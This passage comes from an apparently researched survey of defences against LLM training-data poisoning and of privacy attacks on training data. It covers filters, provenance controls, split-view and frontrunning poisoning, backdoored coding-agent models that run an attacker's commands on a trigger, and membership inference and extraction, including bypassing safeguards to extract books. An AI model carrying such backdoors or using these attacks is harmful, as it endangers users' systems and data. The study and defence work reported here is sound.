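With only 50 questions per figure, chance alone can shift a result by more than ten percentage points, so small differences between rows mean little. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from the two strongest defences as marginal. That seems to understate the effect of paraphrasing, which gave the lowest figure for every target on GPT-4.1. On the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing cut favourable mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24%, though mentions of the UK went up. Even so, developers would be unlikely to accept a model that retained this much of an attacker's preference.

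The researchers count 11 defences, including the random removal. Four of the others looked for anomalies in embeddings, and after each one GPT-4.1 mini still named the target between 30% and 82% of the time. The last was a classifier trained on actual poisoned examples for the same four targets, which no real defender would have. It stopped the attack for Stalin but failed for the other three.

These filters judge examples one at a time, even when they use statistics from the whole dataset, and most examples here show almost no sign of poisoning. Asked for two examples of a liquid, the teacher with the pro-UK instruction answered "Tea. Rain." The judge flagged that answer, but most were no more revealing than a correct sum or a corrected spelling mistake. The preference seems to be spread across thousands of small choices of content and wording. In one list of things people forget when planning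 a party, the paraphrasing model changed "bin liners" to "trash bags" but kept the same choice of items. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models pick up common associations during pretraining, which would explain why data from Google's Gemma model also influenced OpenAI's models, but they haven't identified the features responsible.

The attack also requires control of a large share of the fine-tuning data. In most of the experiments, every example was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not the number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite. A plausible reason for the difference is that clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so it doesn't teach the model to ignore it, whereas clean answers to everyday prompts directly counteract a general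 preference. A version of the attack with a trigger did work when half of the examples were clean, but the attacker would still have to control the other half.

A contractor who supplies all the example answers could perhaps carry out this attack by having a biased model write them, but a customer who sends the company a few poisoned emails could not. The researchers tested only short answers and didn't test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern. A reviewer who saw a hundred of the pro-UK answers together might well become suspicious, even if no single answer revealed the bias.

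### Looking for patterns across a whole dataset

A filter can also search for what the poisoned examples have in common. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built such a filter for the image-text pairs used to train models that handle both. They reasoned that a small amount of poison can influence a model only if the poisoned examples push the model in the same direction. An attacker can make each pair look plausible, but the pairs have to repeat something, such as a phrase or a false association.

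TraceGuard first converts every image and caption into an embedding. For each image-caption pair, it finds the ten most similar images and checks whether their captions resemble the pair's caption. It also finds the ten most similar captions and checks whether their images resemble the pair's image. If an attacker has attached one phrase to photographs of many different things, the captions will be similar but the images will not. TraceGuard also measures how often the pair's most common phrase occurs in the whole dataset, and whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit the image's neighbours better.

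None of the six measures works against every attack, so the filter combines them into five rankings of the dataset and counts how many place an example in their top 10%. It sets the initial cut-off where agreement among the rankings drops, so the developer doesn't need to guess how much of the data is poisoned. Finally, it searches for an uncommon phrase that many of the suspected examples share. It can then add examples that contain the phrase but ranked too low, and drop suspected examples that don't contain it.

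Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. When Li and colleagues trained models on the filtered data, their measure of the attack's effect was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 cases and at most 10% in 17. One of the 19 attacks had hardly worked even without a filter, so it is not a useful test of the defence.

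A high detection rate did not guarantee protection. In one case the filter removed 91% of the poison, but the attack measure rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate comparison to confirm the cause, removing only the examples that the filter had detected left this attack with a success rate of 79%, while removing all of the poison reduced it to 1.6%. The examples that the filter missed were enough to sustain the attack, as expected from the arithmetic for LLMs.

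TraceGuard has weaknesses that matter for large datasets. In tests of one attack with varying amounts of poison, it missed the poison at all four levels tested below 5% of the data. Vassilev and colleagues report that older backdoor defences share this weakness. TraceGuard also removed 5–10% of the data in datasets that contained no poison, and 20% of a mixture of several clean sources, because harmless data have repeated patterns too. Li and colleagues warn that such losses may affect some sources more than others and so change the make-up of the remaining data.

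The researchers also tested attackers who had full knowledge of the filter. Varying both the images and the wording of one attack cut the detection rate to 1%, but it also weakened the attack, whose success rate without any filter fell from 87% to 8%. This supports the idea that poison needs some repetition to work. Evasion worked better for another attack. When it used just two alternative phrasings, the filter caught only 13% of the poison, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

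### Why some filters succeed and others fail

TraceGuard's results don't apply directly to text. Several of its measures compare an image with its caption, and the text of a web page has no equivalent pair. In fine-tuning data, a prompt and its answer might serve as a rough substitute, but Li and colleagues didn't test this. The attacks they tested also planted specific false associations or triggered behaviours, which leave a more definite pattern than a general liking for the United Kingdom would.

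A filter's chance of success depends heavily on whether poisoned examples look odd individually or only as a group. If each one contains something odd, such as an invented word, a filter can catch nearly all of them by examining examples separately. If they are individually plausible but share a phrase or an association, the filter has to compare examples with one another, and it needs enough poisoned ones for the pattern to stand out. Attackers can succeed with far fewer, as shown by the backdoor that worked with 0.00016% of the training tokens. Its gibberish would have been easy to filter out, but Hu and colleagues found that poison written as plain prose worked better than poison written as sample conversations. Their documents resembled ordinary technical writing and stated the rule that the model was meant to learn. When the trigger is a common string, such documents give a filter very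 little to detect, and Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch almost all of the poison.

Many filters also fail when poison looks more normal than clean data, because they flag whatever looks unusual. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes poison hidden in training data that is offered as a way to raise scores on well-known tests. A perplexity filter set to flag at most 5% of clean examples caught 2.8% of the poison in one dataset and none of the poison with meaning-based triggers, because the poisoned inputs were more fluent than the clean ones. A filter that flagged examples with a high loss did even worse, with AUCs of 0.029, 0 and 0 on three datasets. An AUC of 0 means that every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one, so the filter would have removed clean examples and kept the poison. Reversing the rule would have separated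 the two groups perfectly, but a defender can't tell from the data in advance whether poison will score higher or lower. Several filters did just as badly on poisoned contributions to a crowdsourced dataset, where most versions caught nothing, according to *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026).

The effect an example has on the model is a more promising signal. *GradSentry* (2026) describes a filter that computes each example's gradient, the change the example would make to the model's parameters. The changes from backdoor examples were spread over more directions than those from clean examples, and the filter uses this difference to set its threshold for each dataset. It worked across several fine-tuning datasets and types of attack, including cases with little data. However, computing a separate gradient for every example takes a lot of memory, and the method has not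 been tested in pretraining.

Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model. Developers who keep the data can scan it again when better filters appear, but this doesn't repair models already trained on it. Attackers can also test their examples in advance, since several developers publish their data-preparation tools. Graf and colleagues simulated an attacker who ran planted comments through such tools and used another LLM to revise them over several rounds. The revisions didn't significantly improve the comments' chances of remaining in the dataset, but that pipeline selects for quality and wasn't designed to detect poison.

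## Can provenance records, hashes and signatures keep poisoned data out?

Provenance records, hashes and signatures can keep out poison that someone adds after a trusted party has recorded the data. They cannot stop poison that was already there or that the trusted party added, because they only establish where a text came from and whether it has changed. They don't examine its contents as a filter would, so a poisoned document can still have a valid signature.

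### What each control proves

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one letter gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The company with the customer assistant could hash its email archive in January, store the hash somewhere safe, and hash the archive again before training in June. If the hashes match, the archive hasn't changed. But an intruder who can alter the archive and also overwrite the stored hash can make the check pass by storing the altered archive's hash.

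A digital signature links a file to whoever approved it. The signer creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. To sign a dataset, they hash it and use the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it. A certificate authority, an organisation that verifies identities, can confirm that the public key belongs to a particular person or firm. A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved exactly this version, but not that they read it. A contractor could sign thousands of example answers that a biased model had written.

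An append-only log records a dataset's history. Each entry describes one event, such as the removal of duplicates, and includes the hash of the entry before it. Altering an old entry changes its hash, which no longer matches the copy in the next entry, so a forger would have to rewrite every later entry too. If the log's keeper regularly signs the latest hash and gives copies to outsiders, even the keeper can't change earlier entries unnoticed. The log cannot show that the entries were true when they were written.

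The NSA and its partner agencies want a new log entry for every lasting change to an item, even cropping a picture. They concede that developers may need to delete old material, but the log is designed to prevent deletion. The company could largely avoid this conflict by logging only the hashes of its emails and storing the emails elsewhere. It could then erase an email without changing the log, although someone who guessed the text of a short email could confirm the guess by hashing it and finding the same hash in the log.

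A bill of materials for a dataset is an inventory that lists each source with its version, hash, supplier and licence, along with the processing steps. For a model, it also lists the training datasets and any earlier model the developer built on. The inventory alone doesn't prove what went into the dataset or model, because its author can leave things out, and a signature only shows who is answerable for the omission. But when someone discovers poison in a public dataset, the inventory lets a company quickly check whether it used the affected version.

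### Content that changes after a curator lists it

These controls became prominent after Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* how cheaply an outsider could change well-known datasets. Many image datasets are lists of links with captions, and users may download the images years after the curator did. Some domain names expire in the meantime, and whoever buys one controls what later users receive from it. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because the curator and the user see different content.

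At 2023 prices, less than $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset, which was enough for attacks in earlier research. The table shows what $1,000 would have bought in seven of the datasets, and whether their curators published hashes.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share controllable for $1,000 | Hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
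| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | Yes, before the study |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% | Yes, before the study |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | At least 0.17% | No |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | Yes, after the study |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | Yes, after the study |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | Only approximate ones |
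| OBELISC | 2023 | 0.09% | At least 0.01% | No |

To test whether so little control was enough for an attack, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The model they trained on it misclassified a chosen image in 60% of trials. They also bought some of the expired domains and, without serving any images, counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had already used the attack and found none.

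To defend against split-view poisoning, the curator can publish a hash of each image next to its address. The download tool then hashes each image it receives and discards any that don't match. This completely prevents the attack if the curator made the hashes beforehand, but it also discards a great deal of harmless data, because resizing or recompressing an image changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the available images and leave a third of the original dataset.

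COYO-700M uses perceptual hashes, which stay the same when an image changes only slightly. These would prevent many harmless images from being rejected, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match a perceptual hash. The agencies suggest that curators periodically download everything again and review whatever has changed. That could keep the harmless images without weakening the check, but it would be an enormous job for a dataset of billions of images.

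Only some datasets have adopted hashes. Six began to publish them after the researchers contacted their maintainers, and the researchers added an optional hash check to the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Three large datasets that appeared after the researchers first released their findings still came without hashes. Published hashes also help only if downloaders check them. For both PubFig and FaceScrub, the researchers examined the six most popular download scripts and found only one that implemented the check.

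Hashes also depend on the curator's honesty, because a dishonest curator could give one user a different list from everyone else's. Carlini and colleagues therefore propose public logs of each dataset's addresses, captions and hashes, so that users can confirm they all received the same list.

### Edits made just before a snapshot

Text for LLMs often comes as a stored copy, so an attacker has to poison it before someone makes the copy. Buying an expired domain afterwards won't change what later users download. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its English edition twice a month. Volunteers revert much of the vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever a page contained when the snapshot software reached it. The software worked through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit so that volunteers probably wouldn't revert it before the software copied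 the page, an attack Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

An attacker could have poisoned an estimated 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. The estimate uses cautious assumptions about timing but does not account for the site's limits on rapid editing or its bans on abusive users, so a real attacker would probably poison far fewer articles. For Wikipedias in other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

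A hash check would not detect this attack. The snapshot is authentic and Wikipedia really did publish it, vandalism included. What helps is forcing the attacker to keep the edit in place for longer. If the software visited articles in random order, the attacker wouldn't know when to strike, and the share of articles protected would be roughly

1 − D/T

where D is the average time volunteers take to find vandalism and T is the length of the whole snapshot. With D at 2.5 hours and T at 24 hours, this protects about 90% of articles, assuming that the attacker doesn't keep putting the edit back.

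Alternatively, Wikipedia could copy each article, wait, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make during the wait before publishing the snapshot. The researchers estimate that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. A day's delay rarely makes a training set less useful. Neither measure helps against an edit that no moderator notices, and an attacker could choose neglected articles, small language editions or subtle changes of wording.

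Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the study appeared. In their May 2025 guidance, the agencies still described the snapshots as taken at known times and urged collectors to randomise or delay them. This suggests that Wikipedia had not adopted either remedy by then, but the evidence is weak because the agencies based their account of the attack on the 2023 study.

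### Why web crawls are harder

The agencies' warning that crawled text has no trusted original applies to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many LLM developers use. A hash can confirm that a developer received the file that Common Crawl stored, but nobody approved the pages before they were archived. Comparing a page with last month's copy does not help much either, because honest owners rewrite their pages so often that even a complete change is not suspicious.

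The agencies' advice to trust only what many sites carry comes from Carlini and colleagues. It has some merit for facts and captioned images, because an attacker needs access to ten sites instead of one to place a false caption on ten independent sites. But the attacker's work grows only in proportion to the number of sites required. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, an attacker must try roughly 190,000 pages. If every poisoned comment needed ten copies, that number would rise to about 1.9 million, which is a smaller obstacle for automated software than for a person.

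It is also hard to tell whether sites are independent. Many sites copy Wikipedia, so one vandalised article could reappear on dozens of them and seem well supported. One person can own many domains or post the same comment on many forums.

The rule would also exclude much of the valuable text on the web, because most essays, local news reports and forum answers appear in only one place. Developers would also have to count copies before deduplication removes them. They could instead look for claims that different sites make in different words, but this requires software that can recognise matching claims. This check would also do little against a backdoor document whose sentences are all true except for an association with a trigger. Carlini and colleagues left the details to future work, and neither they nor the agencies report how much poison the rule would stop.

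*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, calls for better provenance together with filtering, validation and probably continual monitoring of model outputs. Provenance records alone cannot keep poisoned data out of web crawls.

### Site owners who serve bad data openly

The controls described so far are meant to stop outsiders from tampering with someone else's content, but Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, asks site owners to poison their own. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage AI systems. They provide a practically endless supply of faulty material, including code with logic errors, and site owners hide links to it in their pages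 for AI companies' crawlers to follow. A source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the members work for major US AI companies.

Provenance checks would pass this material because the page comes from its stated source and the site's owner chose to publish it. If the owner signed the page, the signature would also be valid.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of Poison Fountain and two crawler tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, and found some of it in public archives. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. One tarpit page had also entered FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset.

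Ordinary data preparation offers little protection against Poison Fountain's code. The researchers found invented facts, misuse of programming interfaces or broken logic in 66.5% of the samples they checked. Yet 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed a public pipeline for preparing training code, almost the same rate as real code from GitHub (95.0%). The pipeline judges code mainly by its format, and the faulty code is well formatted.

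None of this shows that the campaign has damaged a model. The attacks that succeed with about 250 documents train a model to respond to a trigger in one consistent way. The campaign's faults are varied, so they may need to make up a much larger share of the data to do noticeable harm. The campaign also seems small. Zhang and colleagues found 3,312 Reddit posts in which people discussed or took action against AI, and only 151 of them concerned data poisoning.

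Provenance records still help here, because a developer who has kept the address of every page can exclude sites known to take part. A crawler can also avoid some of the material by obeying robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should skip. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for a popular type of web forum, adds the hidden links to every page for visitors who haven't logged in, but by default it also lists the poisoned pages in robots.txt. A person checking the forum in a browser would notice nothing, so looking at a site is not enough to vet it.

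### Poisoned models for coding agents

Developers also download models that other people have fine-tuned, and the effects of any poisoned training data come with them. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* (November 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) could make coding agents run an attacker's code. Minnich and two other members of that Microsoft team also worked with outside researchers on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which measured such an attack.

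The attacker in the study fine-tunes an open model on coding tasks, some of them poisoned, and publishes the result as an improved version. The model works normally until a trigger appears in something it reads, such as a file in the user's project. It then issues the attacker's command, and the software around the model runs it with the agent's permissions, which are often the same as the user's. The researchers tested two small Qwen models with commands that deleted files, leaked the user's activity or gave the attacker access to the computer.

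The attack needed a high proportion of poisoned data. With one poisoned example for every two clean ones, it succeeded in 84% to 95% of trials on public software projects that were not in the training data. With one for every four, it succeeded in 33% to 63%. In tests of one command, it never worked on these projects when the ratio was one to ten or lower. A publisher who controls the whole dataset could therefore carry out this particular attack, but a stranger who slips a few examples into someone else's dataset would struggle to.

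Ordinary quality tests would not have exposed the backdoor. The poisoned fine-tuning made the models worse at coding, but brief further training on clean tasks recovered much of the loss and left the attack success rate almost unchanged. After this training, the smaller poisoned model scored 35.6% on one coding benchmark, compared with 31.0% for the clean original.

A signature would not have helped either, since the attacker could have signed their own model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model's files from malicious behaviour that the model has learned, and malware scanners can find only the code. Syros and colleagues note that there is no established way to certify that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors.

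Vetting the supplier would have had a better chance. A company that accepted models only from firms it could identify and hold responsible would have rejected an anonymous upload, however good its scores. It could also have asked for the training data. The poisoned examples worked on unfamiliar projects only when they included written reasoning that acknowledged the trigger, and without it the success rate fell to 1% or less. A reviewer would probably have noticed so many examples that openly mentioned a trigger. But a dishonest supplier could hand over a clean dataset and claim to have trained on it. To verify that claim, the company would need signed records from the training run, made by someone other than the supplier.

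Signing is more useful when an attacker alters a model after its developer has released it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, could plant hidden behaviour in a capable agent. Any such edit changes the model file's hash, so the developer's signature would no longer match. The table compares what each control would catch.

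| How the poison gets in | Checking the developer's signature | Vetting the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a dataset or model after its developer signs it | Catches it | Little help if the developer is honest |
| An unknown publisher poisons its own model | Misses it | Likely to reject the publisher |
| A reputable supplier unknowingly trains on poisoned data | Misses it | Helps only if the supplier shares its data or convincing test results |
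| An attacker takes over a reputable supplier's release process | Misses it if the attacker can sign | Misses it |

Few users can rely on such checks yet. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, has introduced model signing, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that adoption is limited and that platforms share no standard for verifying models.

A supplier's good name offers limited protection too. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that two releases of Microsoft's software package for building agents contained malware that stole login credentials. The attack targeted software rather than training data, but a dataset or model from a trusted firm could be compromised in the same way. The company could reduce the risk by waiting before it adopts a new release, so that other users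 have time to find problems. Waiting works better for malware, which scanners and users can detect, than for a backdoor that stays dormant until its trigger appears.

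## How much can an attacker learn about an LLM's training data?

An attacker can usually learn little about a document that appeared once in an LLM's pretraining data, but much more about text that was repeated many times or used for fine-tuning. Developers need to know how much leaks without controls to judge how well those controls work. Researchers have disagreed widely about this baseline, partly because many of their tests couldn't distinguish memorization from good guessing.

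### How the likelihood-ratio attack works

A low loss alone is weak evidence of membership, because some text is easy for any model to predict. An email that says "Thank you for your help" will have a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to compare the target model with a similar "reference model" that did not train on the text. If only the target predicts the text well, the target may have memorised it, but if both models do, the text is probably just easy to predict.

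The likelihood-ratio attack, which Carlini and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses many reference models. The attacker gathers data like the target's and trains each reference model on a different random half, so that about half of the models have seen any given record. The attacker then measures the record's loss on every model. This gives two groups of losses, one from models trained with the record and one from models trained without it. Finally, the attacker measures the loss on the target and calculates

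Λ = p(loss | trained with the record) / p(loss | trained without it)

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the record was in the target's training data, while a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way.

Suppose someone wants to know whether the company with the customer assistant trained on a particular complaint. The complaint's average loss is 3.0 on reference models trained with it and 3.2 on those trained without it, and the losses in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the loss on the company's model is 3.0, that loss is about 7.4 times as likely if the company trained on the complaint as if it didn't. A loss of 3.1, halfway between the averages, is equally likely either way. With real LLMs, the two groups' losses often overlap much more, because one record among millions barely changes the model.

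Hayes and colleagues tested whether earlier attacks on LLMs had done badly because the attacks were weak or because LLMs reveal little. They pretrained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on subsets of a public web dataset, and used 128 reference models for each main attack. When the models trained once on the usual amount of text for their size, the attacks' AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Larger models weren't consistently more vulnerable. The AUC was highest for a model with 85 million parameters and only 0.553 for the largest model.

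The attack beat chance, but few attackers could afford to pretrain 128 LLMs, and cheaper attacks would probably do worse. The AUC exceeded 0.7 only when the researchers trained models in atypical ways. For example, it rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when a small model was trained twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it. It reached 0.797 for another model trained for ten passes over its data. Changing only the order of the training data could also reverse the attack's predictions about individual records.

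The records easiest to identify as training data were still hard to extract. Of the 1,000 records that the attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. When the researchers gave the model the beginning of each one, they found that extracting even the easiest with 90% probability would take more than 230,000 attempts.

### Why many earlier tests were unreliable

Some earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 for attacks that used much less compute. Hayes and colleagues point out that these studies often took members from before the model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. The two groups then differ in dates, names and topics, so an attack can score well by recognising recent text. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which classifiers that never queried the model beat the published attacks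 on several tests built this way.

Banaei and colleagues avoided the problem by randomly choosing which document to train on from each of 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty. They used OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data and recipe. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's pretraining with the chosen documents inserted. The institute's own version, trained on the same data without these documents, served as a near-perfect reference model that no real attacker would have.

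Training on a document once left a measurable trace. In 85.4% of the 4,832 pairs of ordinary documents that were new to the model, the document chosen for training became more predictable relative to its partner. The attack had an AUC of 0.767, but it identified only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. At that threshold, if members made up 0.2% of the documents tested, more than 99% of the documents flagged would be non-members. Attacks that used no reference model had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.57.

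In the same experiment, training the model on scientific papers also made it better at predicting scientific papers that the researchers had kept out of training. This effect was nearly twice as large as the additional effect of training on a particular paper. An attacker who doesn't compare a paper with unseen papers on similar subjects could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had trained on that paper.

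Membership inference works better on some types of text than others. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each type of document, the attack detected 52% of short posts from a question-and-answer site at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 5.5% of full scientific papers. Averaging scores over groups of 20 documents raised the AUC to 0.990, although this required the near-perfect reference model and comparable unseen documents. A customer who has written to the company 20 times may therefore be much easier to identify than one who has written once.

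Flawed comparisons still appear in recent work. In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) report large improvements over other attacks for an attacker with full access to the model. They fine-tuned models on questions and answers until they were strongly memorised. For non-members, they used questions about events after the models' original training, or questions paired with wrong answers. But a model that has already learned the capital of France will respond differently to "Paris" and to a wrong answer, even if it never trained on that exact question. The test therefore can't separate the attack's ability to detect training examples from its ability to detect whether the model has learned a fact.

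### What "model inversion" covers

Model inversion began with smaller, specialised models. In 2014, Fredrikson and others used a model that recommended doses of the blood thinner warfarin to infer patients' genetic markers from their doses and basic personal details. The following year, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart attacked face-recognition models. They started with a person's name and adjusted an image until the model identified it as that person with high confidence, which often produced a recognisable face.

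Both attacks inferred a model's input from its output, but neither necessarily recovered a training example. The face was an image the model associated with a name, and the link between dose and genes could hold for patients who were not in the training data. For LLMs, "model inversion" now covers three different attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker obtains | Must it have been in the training data? |
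|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting memorised text | Access to the model, and perhaps the start of a passage | The passage, exactly or nearly so | Yes |
| Inferring attributes | Some facts about a person | A likely value for another fact | No |
| Rebuilding inputs from internal signals | Numbers that the model computes while it processes text | The text it is processing | No, it could be a user's current message |

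The term "model extraction" is just as confusing. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it for different attacks, including copying the model itself, recovering memorised text through prompts, and reconstructing private text, which can involve using the model's internal states. Reconstruction usually requires access that an ordinary user of the company's assistant wouldn't have, so it matters most when organisations share the work of training or running a model.

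An attribute inference attack can succeed without any leak from the training data. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, gave three multilingual models people's names, sometimes with another personal detail, and asked for their email addresses. The models gave the correct address in at most 0.06% of attempts. Roughly 80% of the correct addresses were at Gmail, and most closely followed the person's name. The models could also guess such addresses for people who weren't in their training data. A correct guess still gives a stranger someone's address, but leaving that person's emails out of training wouldn't have prevented it.

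### How much text can an attacker extract?

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known early result for a commercial chatbot in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They first had nine open models generate a billion tokens each and searched public training data for matching passages of at least 50 tokens. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the output was memorised text, and each model produced hundreds of thousands or millions of different memorised passages.

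ChatGPT at first seemed to reveal almost none of its training data. Researchers then found a way to make it stop behaving like a chatbot, and they recovered more than 10,000 training examples for $200. The chatbot training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. The weakness was specific to that model, and the researchers told OpenAI about it before publishing.

In tests in August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues obtained much longer passages (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). The table gives the largest share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered from each of four commercial models in a single run.

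| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures don't rank the models by risk. Although they chose mostly books that they expected to be heavily memorised, most of their experiments across 11 copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text. The 95.8% figure is a poor guide to the risk for private data because a famous novel, unlike a customer's email, is probably quoted and copied all over the web.

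Models also reproduce some training text when nobody is attacking them. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) checked the output of three open models against their complete training data. At most 0.03% of outputs were complete copies of training text at least 50 tokens long when the prompts were ordinary sentences, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% when the prompts were the openings of training documents. With no prompt at all, the models reproduced about as much training text as under attack, or more, in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. Most of it was licences, code and templates, so the amount of copied text is a poor measure of harm.

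### When does a match count as extraction?

A short match between a model's output and its training data may be a coincidence. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum for an extraction claim as 50 tokens, about 37 words. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) shows why length matters by testing whether a model given the beginnings of Wikipedia passages completed them word for word.

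| Length of completion | Passages from the training data | False positive rate, based on passages written later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For the short completions, the false positive rate was about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. A test that used only training passages would have counted all 7.54% as memorised.

Cooper criticises another 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, for a more serious version of this mistake. The paper reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Those figures include matches as short as five words and combine the results of 100 attempts for each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries that could give away some of the wording. Cooper accepts that the longest passages, some of them hundreds of words long, were genuine extractions and that fine-tuning can bring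 out text memorised earlier. But the experiments don't support the claim that the models had memorised almost the whole book.

A model can also memorise text that nobody could realistically extract. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*. For 68.5% of the book, the model gave the text a higher probability than any comparable passage from a later book by the same author. Yet an attacker who made 100,000 attempts at each passage could expect to recover only 12.3% of the book word for word. Some of the other passages were so improbable that extracting them would take longer than the age of the universe, even at a thousand attempts per second.

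### Did Llama 3.2 reveal private data?

In *Model Inversion Attacks on Llama 3*, Sivashanmugam (2025) claims to have extracted passwords, email addresses and account details from a small Meta model with about 1 billion parameters. He uses "model inversion" to mean extracting memorised text. He gave the model prompts such as "my email id is:". The outputs he lists include part of a password, a bank's postal address, and an email address, phone number and LinkedIn link for a man called Vishal. Web searches confirmed that the bank's address was real and that the link led to a real person.

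This is weak evidence that private data leaked. The model may well have memorised the bank's address, but banks publish their addresses. A web search can't confirm whether a password came from the training data. The LinkedIn link is the most suggestive result, but Vishal is a common name, and Sivashanmugam doesn't report checking whether the email address and phone number belonged to the same man. Even if they did, finding them online wouldn't prove they were in Meta's training data, which is not public.

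A better test would compare the probability the model assigns to these details with the probability it assigns to similar details that were not in its training data. Sivashanmugam did not make this comparison or report a success rate. The outputs could be memorised, invented or a mixture of the two.

Luo and colleagues gave models the 100 tokens that came before real email addresses and phone numbers in the training data. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers correctly. For most of the correct completions, the prompt already contained much of the answer. For example, a phone number might follow a fax number that differed by one or two digits.

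When the researchers asked for lists of contact details, fewer than 1% of the email addresses and phone numbers the models produced were real. They call this leakage negligible, but the largest model still produced 140 real addresses and 2,074 real numbers. Some outputs were general contact addresses, so the number of people affected is unclear. The researchers studied only pretraining and warn that fine-tuning may create other risks.

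### Why fine-tuning on private data is riskier

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records usually has a small dataset and may train on it several times. In experiments by Hayes and colleagues, repeated passes over the data made membership inference easier. The company's records also come last in training, so little further training weakens their effect. When Banaei and colleagues inserted documents early in the final stage of pretraining, at most 21% of the peak effect remained at the end of that stage, compared with up to 82% for documents inserted late. After the model was then turned into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained.

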